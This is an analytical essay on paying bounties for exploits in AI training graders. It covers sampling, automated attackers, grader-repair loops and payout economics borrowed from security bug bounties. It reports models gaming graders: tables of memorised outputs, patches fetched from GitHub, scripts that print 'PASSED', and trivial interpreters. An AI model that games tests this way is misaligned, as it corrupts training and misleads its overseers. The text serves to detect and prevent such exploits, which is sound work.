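Suppose the company's bounty brings in valid reports on 150 of its 1,000 tasks. If the finders attacked every task, the other 850 are probably in decent condition. If they attacked only 300, half the tasks they tried were exploitable, and the 700 they never opened could include another 350 exploitable ones. The company would receive the same reports in both cases.

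It can tell them apart by also paying for coverage. It could draw 50 of the 850 unreported tasks at random and pay a skilled person a fixed fee to attack each one for a set time. That person would record what they tried, even if they found nothing. If they can exploit 10 of the 50, the estimated rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. That is between about 95 and 280 of the 850 tasks. If they can exploit none, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. These estimates include only exploits that this person could find in the time allowed. The overlap between independent reports offers another way to estimate how many exploits remain.

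Under a fixed fee, however, the person earns the same for a careless search as for a thorough one. The company could include a few tasks with exploits it already knows about and see whether the person finds them. This costs little, and without it a report of no exploits in the other tasks would be hard to trust.

A company that pays for coverage still needs the bounty. A random sample of 50 tasks leaves 800 unexamined, and a contractor who happens to notice a strange test in one of those needs a reason to report it. The company can use the sample to judge how much to worry about the rest and whether to spend more on searching.

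### Models, reviewers and the training run

The company also has to weigh an internal bounty against other ways of finding exploits, and the automated attacker is by far the cheapest. Rajan paid $14.36 in model fees for the stronger attacker's runs on the 49 tasks and the scripts that checked its patches. At that rate, the company could attack all 1,000 of its tasks and check the results for about $300, excluding staff time and the computing needed to run the tests.

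People may still notice weak tests that models overlook. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken. Language-model agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running the tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view from the instruction, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the automated analysis.

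The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, compared with 200 for the agents and the researcher. The largest difference was in tests that check too little of what the task asks for, the flaw most likely to allow exploits. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (roughly 69), this was the problem the engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1% (roughly 30) for the agent-based review.

Some of the engineers' additional findings could be mistakes, because the engineers judged the tests rather than recording wrong solutions that passed them. The percentages refer to the whole benchmark, but the engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks, so they could not have found any weak tests that the filter missed among the other 445. The reviewing also took a lot of work, with five people on each of 286 tasks, or 1,430 reviews in total.

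Attacking the tests seems to reveal more than reading them. Rajan's attacker exploited 23 of 100 tasks drawn from this benchmark after engineers had repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. Another 35 had passing patches that Rajan's checks couldn't classify as right or wrong. Rajan's rate isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Rajan counted tasks with a working exploit and OpenAI counted the most common complaint. But a company that wants people to find exploits should probably give them a copy of the environment and a budget for running attacks, as well as the test files.

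The model in training also finds flaws, though not deliberately. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter model across 147 environments, which the team had audited beforehand. During training, they examined the model's attempts every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each round, and merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Some of these fixes were for broken tasks rather than exploits. Zarov and colleagues call the model "the most thorough auditor" because many kinds of flaw first appeared in its attempts rather than in code review.

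The most widespread flaw, found in 60 environments, was returning some form of the reference answer to the model, often in feedback or error messages. Other exploits were visible in the scores. In one environment, the task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. An interpreter that printed "error" for every program received 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. The auditors searched for such clusters of identical scores. They also took the three best sessions in each environment and rebuilt the submitted work to see what it did.

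By the time anyone notices an exploit during training, the grader has already rewarded the model for it, perhaps thousands of times. The model also finds only the exploits it happens to try. But every exploit found in training is one the model can reach, whereas an engineer who finds an exploit by reading test files has to guess whether the model can reach it.

A bounty could use this by paying people who spot exploits in training logs. The scope rule already allows it, because an attempt by the model proves an exploit as well as one the finder wrote.

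### Whether patching can keep up

One objection applies to all of these finders. Reinforcement learning increases whatever behavior the grader rewards, and no grader for a complicated task captures everything its designers want. As models take on longer tasks with more tools, there are more ways to pass without doing the work, and training uses more computing power to search for them. The number of people looking for exploits doesn't grow as fast. On this argument, a bounty may help for a few years but will eventually fail, because people fix exploits one at a time while the search for new ones keeps getting stronger.

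Zarov and colleagues saw one exploit replace another in this way. In one set of coding tasks, the repositories' histories still contained the official fixes. After the researchers removed those histories, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

In another environment, an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler instead made a table of the correct outputs for the test programs. The environment already guarded against such tables by renaming variables and changing the spacing in the programs before grading, but the agent's table ignored names and spacing. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289.

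The compiler case also suggests, as a partial reply, that one repair can close many exploits at once. Zarov and colleagues changed the programs more deeply, for example by adding redundant parentheses and writing constants in a different form, and the table's failure rate rose from 0% to 98.6%. They regard new test programs for every build as the complete fix, since no table could contain the answers in advance. This kind of repair doesn't require anyone to predict which table the next model will write.

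Models can search for exploits and repair the graders. Zeng and colleagues first moved each grader into a separate sandbox, which received only the files that the agent was supposed to produce. A language model with access to the grader's code then tried to exploit it, and the same model in another role repaired any flaws the attack revealed. Each repair had to pass a review, and the repaired grader had to accept both earlier honest solutions and a new honest attempt. The cycle then repeated on the repaired grader, for up to 15 rounds.

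GPT-5.6-Luna, which did this work, was weaker than the models that later tested the result. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the stronger Claude Opus 5 exploited the graders of 102 command-line tasks, and in which it passed when working honestly.

| State of the graders | Exploited without seeing the grader | Exploited after reading the grader | Honest passes |
|---|---|---|---|
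| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| In a separate sandbox | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Attacking again after each repair mattered. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks, made a single repair and applied the same checks, Opus 5 still succeeded in 83.3% of attempts after reading the grader. In one task, the attacker disabled a function that the tests used to compare numbers. The repair added a new comparison function, and the next attack overwrote that too. A company that closes a bounty report after the first repair would miss the second exploit, so it should let finders attack the repaired grader and claim another bounty.

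These results partly answer the objection. A weaker model protected graders against a stronger one, so a more capable attacker doesn't necessarily defeat the defense. But an attacker that could read the grader still beat it most of the time after 15 rounds, and on a set of automatically generated tasks, Opus 5 exploited the grader in 35.1% of attempts even without reading it. The experiments also involved no training. Opus 5 had three attempts at each task, whereas a model in training may make far more and can gradually learn from its scores what a hidden grader checks.

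The objection applies more strongly to a bounty than to automated repair, because the company can run more copies of a model but can't easily hire more engineers. But people have knowledge that the models in such a loop may lack, about what a task was for and how much error is acceptable. Rajan left one of the five faulty science graders unrepaired for this reason. That grader accepts a susceptibility map with every value multiplied by 1.34, and to set a stricter limit, someone has to judge how far the method may underestimate the true values. A contractor who knows the field could report the flaw and propose a limit, while another round of automated attacks would only confirm that the grader is too lenient.

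## How much to pay for an exploit

The company's payout has to be high enough to draw skilled people to the exploits that matter, but lower than the amount those exploits would cost the company. Nobody appears to have published a test of different payouts for grader exploits, so the evidence on how people respond to higher payouts comes from computer security. The best evidence is from Google, which raised the top reward in its main bug bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024. The program's rewards had changed little since 2013.

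### What higher rewards brought Google

Wang and colleagues analyzed 957 distinct bugs that 487 researchers reported to this program between January 2023 and December 2024. The program averaged 35.4 bugs a month before the increase and 48.3 after it. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large (12.94 a month, or about 37%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 22.0), but it could come from a trend already under way. To check, they fitted one line to the months before the change and another to the months after, and measured the jump between them. They estimated a jump of 10.08 bugs a month, with an interval from −8.01 to 28.16, so the data don't clearly show that higher rewards increased the number of bugs reported.

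The evidence that higher rewards bring in more bugs is better for the most valuable ones. Google sorts its web domains into tiers, and the top tier covers those where a flaw could have global impact. Google roughly tripled the maximum rewards in that tier and left them unchanged in the lowest one. Top-tier bugs rose by 3 a month, and the estimated jump of 2.34 was statistically significant. Two other Google programs, which didn't change their rewards, had no significant increase in any type of bug.

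To compare these responses, Wang and colleagues calculated elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in the number of bugs received, $Y$, divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid per bug, $R$:

$$\eta = \frac{\%\Delta Y}{\%\Delta R}$$

With an elasticity of 1, a 50% increase in pay goes with 50% more bugs.

| Type of bug | Increase per month | Elasticity | 95% interval |
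|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 12.94 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 5.45 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit (exceptional reports) | 3.17 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Top tier | 3.00 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The top-tier figure is high, but it is based on very few bugs. The published changes imply that Google received about six top-tier bugs in the 18 months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after. One or two more bugs in the earlier period would have lowered the elasticity considerably.

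The average reward is also an imperfect measure of price, because it rises when people send in better bugs. In the two programs that did not change their price lists, the average reward still rose by 76%. Some of the 177% rise in the main program's average may also reflect better bugs, which would make people look less responsive to the price list than they were.

Google had raised its prices by tier, which describes the system an attack affects, rather than by severity, which describes how bad the attack is. The share of all bugs found in the tier below the top two, which covers normal Google applications, fell by about half. People seem to have moved to the tiers that paid more, which supports the company's plan to pay by how many tasks an exploit affects.

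Higher payouts also go to people who would have reported their bugs anyway. Multiplying the average reward by the number of bugs, Google's monthly bill rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000. Each additional bug therefore cost about $11,500, nearly three times the new average reward of $4,175. For a small increase from a payout $P$, the cost of one additional report is

$$P\left(1 + \frac{1}{\eta}\right)$$

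Doubling the number of reports takes six times the payout at an elasticity of 0.2 and about 1.75 times at 1.34. Raising every price is an expensive way to get more reports unless people respond strongly, so a company should save its increases for the exploits it most wants reported.

### Who found the additional bugs

Researchers who had taken part before the increase found many of the additional high-value bugs. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them was much more productive than earlier newcomers. Few had moved from other Google programs. Wang and colleagues suggest that higher rewards may have attracted some of them from other companies' programs, though they have no data on this.

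They think the pattern comes from a mix of professional and incidental researchers. Professionals earn much of their income from bounties and choose work that pays enough to justify the effort. Incidental researchers come across a flaw while using a product. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but paying more than that has little effect on them.

An internal bounty can produce only part of the response that Google got. The company's 130 eligible people can shift their attention to better-paid exploits, as Google's experienced researchers did, but talented outsiders can't join. Most of the 130 also resemble incidental researchers, since they have other work and a salary. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, in which higher pay was effective if workers believed that more effort would produce better results.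 A contractor who knows that an automated attacker has already failed on a grader might not believe that more effort would help.

Several things besides price could have affected Google's results. High-value bugs can take months to find, so a six-month window may miss part of the response, and the number of bugs available to find changes as engineers write new code. Google also gave its cloud products their own bounty program in October 2024, which may have brought publicity. Cloud bugs had made up about 40% of the original program's total before the split. When Wang and colleagues excluded them, the overall increase disappeared but the increase in high-value bugs remained. Top-tier and high-merit reports tapered off in late 2025, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier bugs.

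The study also does not show whether Google's own engineers would have found the same bugs without a bounty. That question matters even more for graders, because an automated attack costs the company little.

### Bounties and salaries

Older research compares the cost of bounties with the cost of staff. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox. The bounties accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

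According to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*, the Chrome program cost $485 a day and the Firefox program $658. The researchers estimated that one developer on a browser security team costs about $500 a day, assuming a $100,000 salary plus 50% overhead. Google paid 371 bounties for bugs in released versions of Chrome, while its most productive internal security researcher found 263 bugs.

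The comparison favors bounties, but it appears to count only the rewards and not the time Google's engineers spent on worthless reports. The researchers warned that the balance could differ for other software. They expected bounties to work best for high-profile projects, whereas a private grader has no profile outside the company.

Mozilla and Google also priced their browser bounties differently. Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 for each confirmed vulnerability in Firefox. Google usually paid $500 or $1,000 for one in Chrome, but offered up to $10,000 for the most serious bugs. Google paid more than twice as many bounties for a similar total. The programs differed in more than price, since Firefox had far more critical vulnerabilities, but a low usual payout with a chance of a large one evidently didn't keep people away from Chrome. Few people could have lived on the rewards from either program,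 and the typical recipient had earned only one.

Later work found bounties somewhat less cost-effective. *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, by Walshe and Simpson, used data to January 2019 on 212 HackerOne programs. The average program cost about $84,000 a year and received 156 valid reports, or about $540 per report. Hiring one more software engineer in London for a year cost $65,133. Average payouts ranged from $225 for a low-severity bug to $7,924 for a critical one.

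They also found that a program's average bounty explained only about 5% of the variation in how many reports it received. This agrees with Google's low elasticity for bugs as a whole. But a count of reports treats trivial and critical bugs alike, so it would miss the shift toward valuable bugs that Google saw. Sridhar and Ng (2021) also concluded that bounties are cost-effective, using HackerOne's data and a statistical method meant to separate cause from correlation. Ng worked for HackerOne, which sells bounty services.

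### A floor and a ceiling for the payout

None of these security prices transfers directly to graders, but the company can work out a range of its own. The floor is the lowest payout that makes searching worthwhile. Suppose a search takes $h$ hours of a person's time, worth $w$ an hour, and has a chance $p$ of producing a report that earns the payout. The person expects to receive $pP$ and gives up $hw$, so the payout has to be at least

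$$P_{\min} = \frac{hw}{p}$$

The ceiling is the most the company should pay. If training would find the exploit with probability $r$, and the company would then lose $L$, the exploit's expected cost is

$$P_{\max} = rL$$

In an invented example, a four-hour search at $100 an hour costs $400 and has a one-in-five chance of success, so the floor, the payout at which a searcher breaks even, is $2,000. If training has a 10% chance of finding an exploit that would cost the company $50,000, the ceiling is the expected loss of $5,000. With a payout of $2,500, a searcher would expect $500 for $400 worth of time. The company would avoid the $5,000 expected loss, leaving $2,500 after the payout to cover checking reports and repairing the grader.

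At the floor price, a searcher would only break even on average. Someone with a one-in-five chance of success per four-hour search has about a 33% chance of earning nothing from five searches, and most people would want more than $2,000 to accept that risk. The chance of a duplicate raises the floor further, because a valid report that arrives second earns nothing. But the floor is lower for employees who search during hours their salary already covers.

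At the same odds, assigning an engineer to search would cost $2,000 in time for each exploit found, $500 less than the bounty. The bounty's advantage depends on people knowing things their managers don't. A contractor who remembers rushing the tests for a set of tasks may have an even chance of finding an exploit there, which brings the cost per find down to $800 in time. A colleague with a one-in-twenty chance would need $8,000 per find, and would sensibly do something else when the payout is $2,500. With a bounty, the people with the best information decide whether to search. If nobody has such knowledge, paying someone by the hour is cheaper.

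The ceiling is much less certain than the floor. Within a few weeks, a company can measure how long searches take and how often they succeed, but it rarely sees what would have happened if nobody had reported an exploit. If an exploit would cause a $50,000 loss, the $2,500 payout makes sense only if the model has at least a 5% chance of finding it during training, and the costs of checking and repair raise that threshold. At a 1% chance, the ceiling is $500, a quarter of the cost of the search.

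### Whether training learns an available exploit

An exploit that training never finds does the company little harm. The most direct experiment so far on whether training finds exploits used tasks with ordinary weak tests, the most common flaw in the coding audits. Rajan makes no claim about training in the audit, but called in an earlier version for an experiment comparing training on repaired and unrepaired tasks. Zhang (2026) ran such an experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each.

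Zhang trained two copies of a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 250 problems for 400 steps. One copy earned its reward by passing the original tests. The other had to pass a different set of about 105 generated tests per problem. Zhang fixed the main analysis and its pass mark in advance, then ran the comparison with five random seeds.

The weak tests made almost no difference to what the model could do. On 292 problems outside the training set, the copy trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher. The gap could plausibly be as large as 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance for a harmless result. Both copies improved over the original model.

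The weak tests did reward wrong programs, so their quality doesn't explain this. On the 77 problems that Zhang had flagged as leaky before training, the stronger tests rejected 45.9% of the attempts that earned a reward, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. Some of the rejected programs were correct, and the generated tests were at fault. Zhang went through all 2,821 rejected programs and classified 47.6% as wrong, with an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%.

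The share of these false passes stayed about the same during training, at 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of the run and 15.2% in the last. It didn't grow when the run was extended to 800 steps either. The model already made the same mistakes before training, and the weak tests let them through. On the problem that persistently let the most wrong programs through, all 55 were different, so the model hadn't settled on one trick. Two other small models showed the same general pattern.

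Part of the explanation is that GRPO rewards correct programs and false passes equally, so false passes get all the reinforcement only when no correct program in the group passes. That happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing attempt.

Zhang's result lowers the value of reporting a single weak test. Almost a third of the training problems were leaky, but together those leaks reduced ability by less than a point. The weak tests also raised the training score by 8.37 points, so a company watching that score would overestimate its progress. The copy trained on weak tests did 1.6 points worse on 47 unseen problems whose own tests were leaky, but this is only a hint of local harm, because Zhang found it after seeing the data and five problems account for most of it. The models were very small by current standards and their mistakes looked like unintentional bugs, so the experiment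 can't rule out a larger effect for models that can plan a way around a grader.

Deliberate exploits can also be hard for training to find. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit. Some were as easy as adding a particular comment to the code, and each problem contained enough hints to work out the exploit. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many variations. The models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless told to look for exploits. Many of the apparent exploits in one run were buggy solutions that got past weak tests.

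The result seems to depend on the model. EleutherAI also fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that instruction, Qwen's rate fell below 5%, while GPT-OSS still exploited the grader in about 25% of cases. For a model like GPT-OSS, learning one exploit can lead to others, so the loss extends beyond the tasks where the model learned the first one.

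### Rare exploits and hard tasks

An exploit that a model almost never tries can still come to dominate its behavior if training continues long enough. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a 1-billion-parameter model earned part of its reward for using a word that the prompt didn't mention. In one set, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word.

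| Hidden word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

By step 100, "Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of stories and was still becoming more common. The researchers conclude that no exploit is too rare for training to amplify, as long as the model sometimes produces it. In the judge experiment in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, however, an exploit never took hold, possibly because the model produced it about 25 times less often than "Tuesday". A run of practical length may end before an exploit that rare becomes common.

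The difficulty of the real task also mattered. In another set of runs, the model had to write short texts that met a list of requirements, and the hidden word was "silver". When the model got partial credit and could improve gradually on seven requirements, the hidden reward took 77 steps to reach the halfway point. When the model got credit only for meeting every requirement, which it almost never did, the hidden reward took 38 steps. The model had no progress to make on the task itself, so the hidden word was the only way to raise the score.

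This is a concern for coding tasks, whose standard reward is all or nothing. It suggests that an exploit is worth more on a task the model can hardly ever solve, including many that companies keep because they look usefully hard. But a hidden word is much easier to produce than most real exploits. Putting one word in a story earns the reward every time, whereas the canned answer to django-11133 requires a working patch that contains a particular value.

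The strongest evidence that training finds exploits comes from larger models in realistic environments. For example, Avalon-M1 repeatedly submitted a worthless WebAssembly interpreter during training. The task was long, the honest solution was hard, and the shortcut was simple, which is close to the conditions under which Prime Intellect saw exploits spread fastest.

The 10% chance in the worked example is therefore too high for an ordinary weak test on a short task and may be far too low for a simple shortcut on a long one. The company can do better than guess by sampling from the model it is about to train. If the model produces an exploit in a share $f$ of its attempts, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ independent attempts is

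$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

An exploit as rare as "Tuesday" has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 64 attempts at one task. If it works on all 200 tasks behind a shared grader, it would appear about 20 times in the 12,800 attempts that make up one pass through the data. An exploit can appear without the model learning it, so these figures only help rank exploits, but sampling is a reasonable way to do that. Zhang drew 16 attempts per problem before training, and the share of false passes closely predicted which problems would leak reward later (a rank correlation of 0.80).

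An exploit that the model uses often will show up in its own attempts, where an automated check may catch it without a bounty. That leaves people to find mostly the exploits that the model rarely tries, which are the least likely to do harm in the next training run. Paying for these makes more sense if the company will use the same graders to train several models, since a stronger model may try things its predecessor didn't. It also makes more sense for exploits that affect many tasks, since even an unlikely one could cause a large loss.

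### Pricing without a rival buyer

In security, a bounty competes with offers from people who want to use the flaw. Exploit brokers buy flaws from researchers and resell them. Wang and colleagues note that brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounty programs, though for a much narrower selection of bugs. SecurityWeek reports that underground prices were already far higher than Google's and Mozilla's bounties in 2013. A software company usually can't match these offers, but its bounty has to be attractive enough that researchers report the flaw rather than sell it elsewhere.

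An exploit in a private grader has no obvious outside buyer, because it works only inside the company's training environments and produces only a high score in a training run, which is useless to a thief. A rival might still pay for an exploit in a public benchmark it wants to score well on, and an environment vendor might want to know about flaws in a competitor's product. But the company with 1,000 tasks can generally base its payout on the cost of searching, without adding a premium to keep the exploit off the market.

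This means that the payout can be much closer to the floor than to the ceiling. In the worked example, paying $4,500 instead of $2,500 would still keep the payout below the expected loss, but there is no rival buyer to outbid. The higher payout would bring in more reports only if people responded to the extra money, and few would at an elasticity as low as Google's overall figure. The company does compete with other uses of people's time. If contractors earn $150 an hour writing new tasks, a four-hour search costs them $600 in lost earnings, and the floor rises to $3,000.

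Being the only buyer also gives the company an unfair advantage once the search is over. The finder has already spent the four hours and can't sell the exploit to anyone else, so a manager could call it minor and offer $300, and it would still be rational to accept. Other contractors would soon learn to expect less than the published price and might not search at all. A company with no rivals therefore has more reason than Google to commit to fixed payouts and give reviewers little room to lower them.

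A company that trains models knows when its next run starts, whereas a software company doesn't know when an attacker will find a flaw. Reporting an exploit before the run can prevent the whole loss, reporting it halfway through prevents perhaps half, and reporting it after the last run on that grader prevents none. The company could pay the full amount only for exploits in graders it plans to use again, and close the bounty on the rest.

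### Prices for the company with 1,000 tasks

The loss depends mostly on how many tasks an exploit affects. Training uses an estimated $2,400 of computing per task, so an exploit on a single task can waste that much, and one in a grader that serves 200 tasks can waste $480,000. The $50,000 in the worked example corresponds to a defect shared by about 20 tasks, which is in the High tier of the company's scope rule. The table applies the same reasoning to the other tiers, again with invented probabilities.

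| Tier | Tasks affected | Loss if training finds it | Chance | Ceiling | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 200 | $480,000 | 10% | $48,000 | $25,000 |
| High | About 20 | $50,000 | 10% | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Medium | 1 | $2,400 | 10% | $240 | $100 |
| Low | 1 | $2,400 | 1% | $24 | $10 |

The Critical payout is based on someone spending a full week on a shared grader. Forty hours at $100 an hour cost $4,000, so with a one-in-five chance of success the floor is $20,000. A payout of $25,000 is above that floor and about half the ceiling. It is large compared with the other payouts, but the company is unlikely to pay it often because there are only five shared graders.

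No payout below the ceiling would justify a four-hour search for a Medium exploit. The company can still pay for Medium exploits that people notice during other work, as Wang and colleagues' incidental researchers do. If writing the report takes half an hour and has an 80% chance of acceptance, the floor is about $63. A $100 payout covers that but leaves $140 for checking the report and repairing the task, so the company might reasonably drop a cheap task instead of fixing it. For the Low tier, even a few minutes of a reviewer's time could use up the money left after the payout. The automated attacker is a better way to collect those exploits.

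The losses in the table include only wasted computing. They leave out the risk that a model which learns to exploit graders will behave worse elsewhere, as MacDiarmid and colleagues found, and the cost of discovering this after release. If the company valued that harm at even $100,000 for each exploit that takes hold, the Medium ceiling would rise from $240 to about $10,000, and paying people to search individual tasks would make sense again. Zhang's results are a reason not to use such a figure for ordinary bugs that slip past weak tests, because programs with those bugs show no sign of cheating. The figure is easier to defend for exploits that a model could only use on purpose, such as replacing Python with a script that prints "PASSED".

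The payout depends heavily on the chance that training finds an exploit, so the company should sample again before each new model starts training. An exploit that the current model produces once in 10,000 attempts may be common in its successor, in which case the payout for similar exploits should rise.

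## Duplicate reports

A searcher can find a real exploit and still earn nothing because a colleague reported it first. The chance of this happening depends on what the company counts as the same exploit, and it affects how much the company has to pay.

### When two exploits are the same

The company can apply the root-cause rule that Wang and colleagues describe at Google by repairing the grader in response to the first report, then running the second submission on the repaired grader. If the second submission now fails, the two reports had the same root cause. If it still passes, it is a new exploit.

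The script that replaces Python and prints "PASSED" works on all 200 tasks behind a shared grader. Running the tests in a separate container would stop it on every task, so the 200 passing submissions share one root cause. Exploits that copy official patches from future versions of the code also share one root cause. Each one retrieves a different patch, but removing those versions from the repositories would stop them all.

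One task can also have several root causes. In Zeng and colleagues' virtual display task, a repair that blocked the empty packages would leave the other two tricks working, so whoever found those tricks should be able to claim bounties for them.

This test for duplicates is weak because its result depends on which repair the company chooses. For django-11133, the canned answer and the patch that crashes on binary data both pass the same weak code test. If the new code test uses random text, it stops the canned answer but not the crashing patch, so the two are separate exploits. If it uses random bytes, it stops both, and the second report is a duplicate. The company should want the broader repair anyway, but the second finder couldn't have predicted that the company would choose it.

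The order of the reports matters too. If the canned answer arrives first, its finder gets the Low payout of $10, and the person who then reports the Medium-tier crashing patch gets nothing for showing that the flaw is more serious. Paying the second person the $90 difference between the Low and Medium payouts would be a cheap way to avoid this.

### Paying by task or by root cause

The company could pay for each affected task, for each root cause, or for each root cause with a bonus based on the number of tasks affected. I found no published comparison of these rules as applied to graders. The table uses invented prices to show how much payouts for the same finds would differ under each rule.

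| What the finder reports | $125 per task | $2,500 per root cause | $50 per root cause plus $125 per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One defect in a shared grader, affecting 200 tasks | $25,000 | $2,500 | $25,050 |
| Three unrelated exploits in one task | $125 | $7,500 | $525 |
| 20 unrelated weak tests, one per task | $2,500 | $50,000 | $3,500 |

Paying per task rewards the finder of a shared defect in proportion to the damage the defect could do, but once someone has claimed a task, nobody has a reason to report other exploits in it. It also encourages the finder of a defect that affects 200 tasks to send 200 reports, each of which someone has to check. If the finder stops after 50, a colleague who hears about the trick can claim the other 150 tasks without discovering anything.

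A flat price per root cause gives the finder no reason to work out how many tasks a defect affects. Someone who finds that the Python program is replaceable might also report that the test runner is replaceable, hoping the reviewers will count two root causes and pay $5,000. The flat price is also far too high for weak tests. The company would pay $50,000 for 20 of them, although their combined expected loss, at a 10% chance each, is $4,800.

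The third rule nearly removes the reward for splitting. Let the payout for a root cause that affects $n$ tasks be

$$P(n) = a + bn$$

where $a$ is the fixed part and $b$ the bonus per task. A finder who splits one defect into $k$ reports, each covering some of the tasks, receives $ka + bn$ and gains $(k-1)a$. With a fixed part of $50, splitting a defect in two earns only $50 more. Bundling two unrelated defects loses the same amount. A small fixed part still pays for half an hour of writing at $100 an hour.

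Under the company's price tiers, a finder can instead earn more by bundling. A finder who reports 20 weak tests separately earns $200 at the Low price or $2,000 at the Medium price, but might earn the High payout of $2,500 by presenting them as one common defect ("the tests use a single value"). That description may be accurate, but each test needs its own repair, so they count as 20 root causes under the company's rule. Google's reviewers can split one report into several bugs. The company could do the same and pay for the root causes its reviewers identify, regardless of how many reports the finder files.

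The team running the bounty should also count the affected tasks itself, by running each reported exploit on every task that uses the same grader. Finders then have no reason to file a separate report for each task, and they don't have to spend days proving how many tasks an exploit affects when it took them an hour to find.

### The race to report first

Bugcrowd's *The State of Bug Bounty* (2015), a report by a company that runs bounties for others, describes the common rule that only the first valid report of a flaw earns a reward. A few programs also give later reporters something, such as part of the reward, and the duplicate clauses that Laszka and colleagues examined state whether a program does this. Paying only the first reporter costs less and gives finders no reason to have friends submit the same flaw, and it also makes finders compete to report first.

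The race wastes time. According to Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues (2021), in *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security*, researchers may spend weeks on the same bug when only one of them will get paid. Suppose one of the company's shared graders has a Critical exploit, and anyone who searches for a week has a one-in-five chance of finding it. If $m$ people search independently and each finder is equally likely to be first, each person's chance of earning the payout is

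$$\frac{1 - 0.8^m}{m}$$

One person searching alone for a week, which is $4,000 worth of time, has a 20% chance of finding the exploit, so the $25,000 payout is worth $5,000 on average. With three searchers, each expects about $4,070, barely more than their time is worth. With ten, each expects about $2,230, and together they spend $40,000 worth of time for an 89% chance that at least one of them finds the exploit. Nobody knows how many colleagues are searching, so too many may try.

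*Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) notes that researchers who hurry to report first often leave out essential details, and that a fuller report arriving second counts only as a duplicate. In ordinary software bug tracking, by contrast, maintainers encourage people to reproduce known bugs. In *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024), an interviewee describes getting several reports of one real vulnerability, some more detailed than others. The first valid report the maintainers reviewed would earn the bounty, which one interviewee thought unfair to whoever wrote the better one. Maintainers ranked duplicates low among their problems, although some called them frustrating. In earlier research that the study cites, bounty hunters found duplicates particularly challenging. This makes sense, since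 hunters lose all the time they spent searching for the bug, while maintainers lose only the time they spend reading the report.

The company could let a finder claim priority with a short first report and allow two days to complete it. The first report would have to include a submission and a log showing that the submission passed. Without the log, people would claim priority for exploits they had only guessed at.

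The third problem is that researchers rush to whatever is new. Bugcrowd reports a large jump in submissions whenever a program launches, as researchers try to find flaws before others do. The company's internal program would probably get most of its duplicates in the first weeks, when finds also come fastest, and many would concern the five shared graders because those carry the highest payout. Browser data is consistent with higher payouts drawing more duplicates. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, found that people rediscovered critical vulnerabilities in Chromium and Firefox more often than less severe ones. They suggest that this is partly because rewards rise with severity.

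### Where the 30–40% figure comes from

Security papers often put the duplicate rate at 30–40%. Cuevas and colleagues give this range and cite a 2016 workshop paper by Zhao, Laszka, Maillart and Grossklags. Judging by the close match, the range probably comes from Bugcrowd's 2015 report, in which duplicates made up 39.5% of submissions to public programs and 32.1% of those to invitation-only ones. eWEEK's *Average Bug Bounty Payout Now Over $500, Bugcrowd Finds* gives later counts from the same platform of 19,574 duplicates among 54,114 submissions by March 2016, or 36%.

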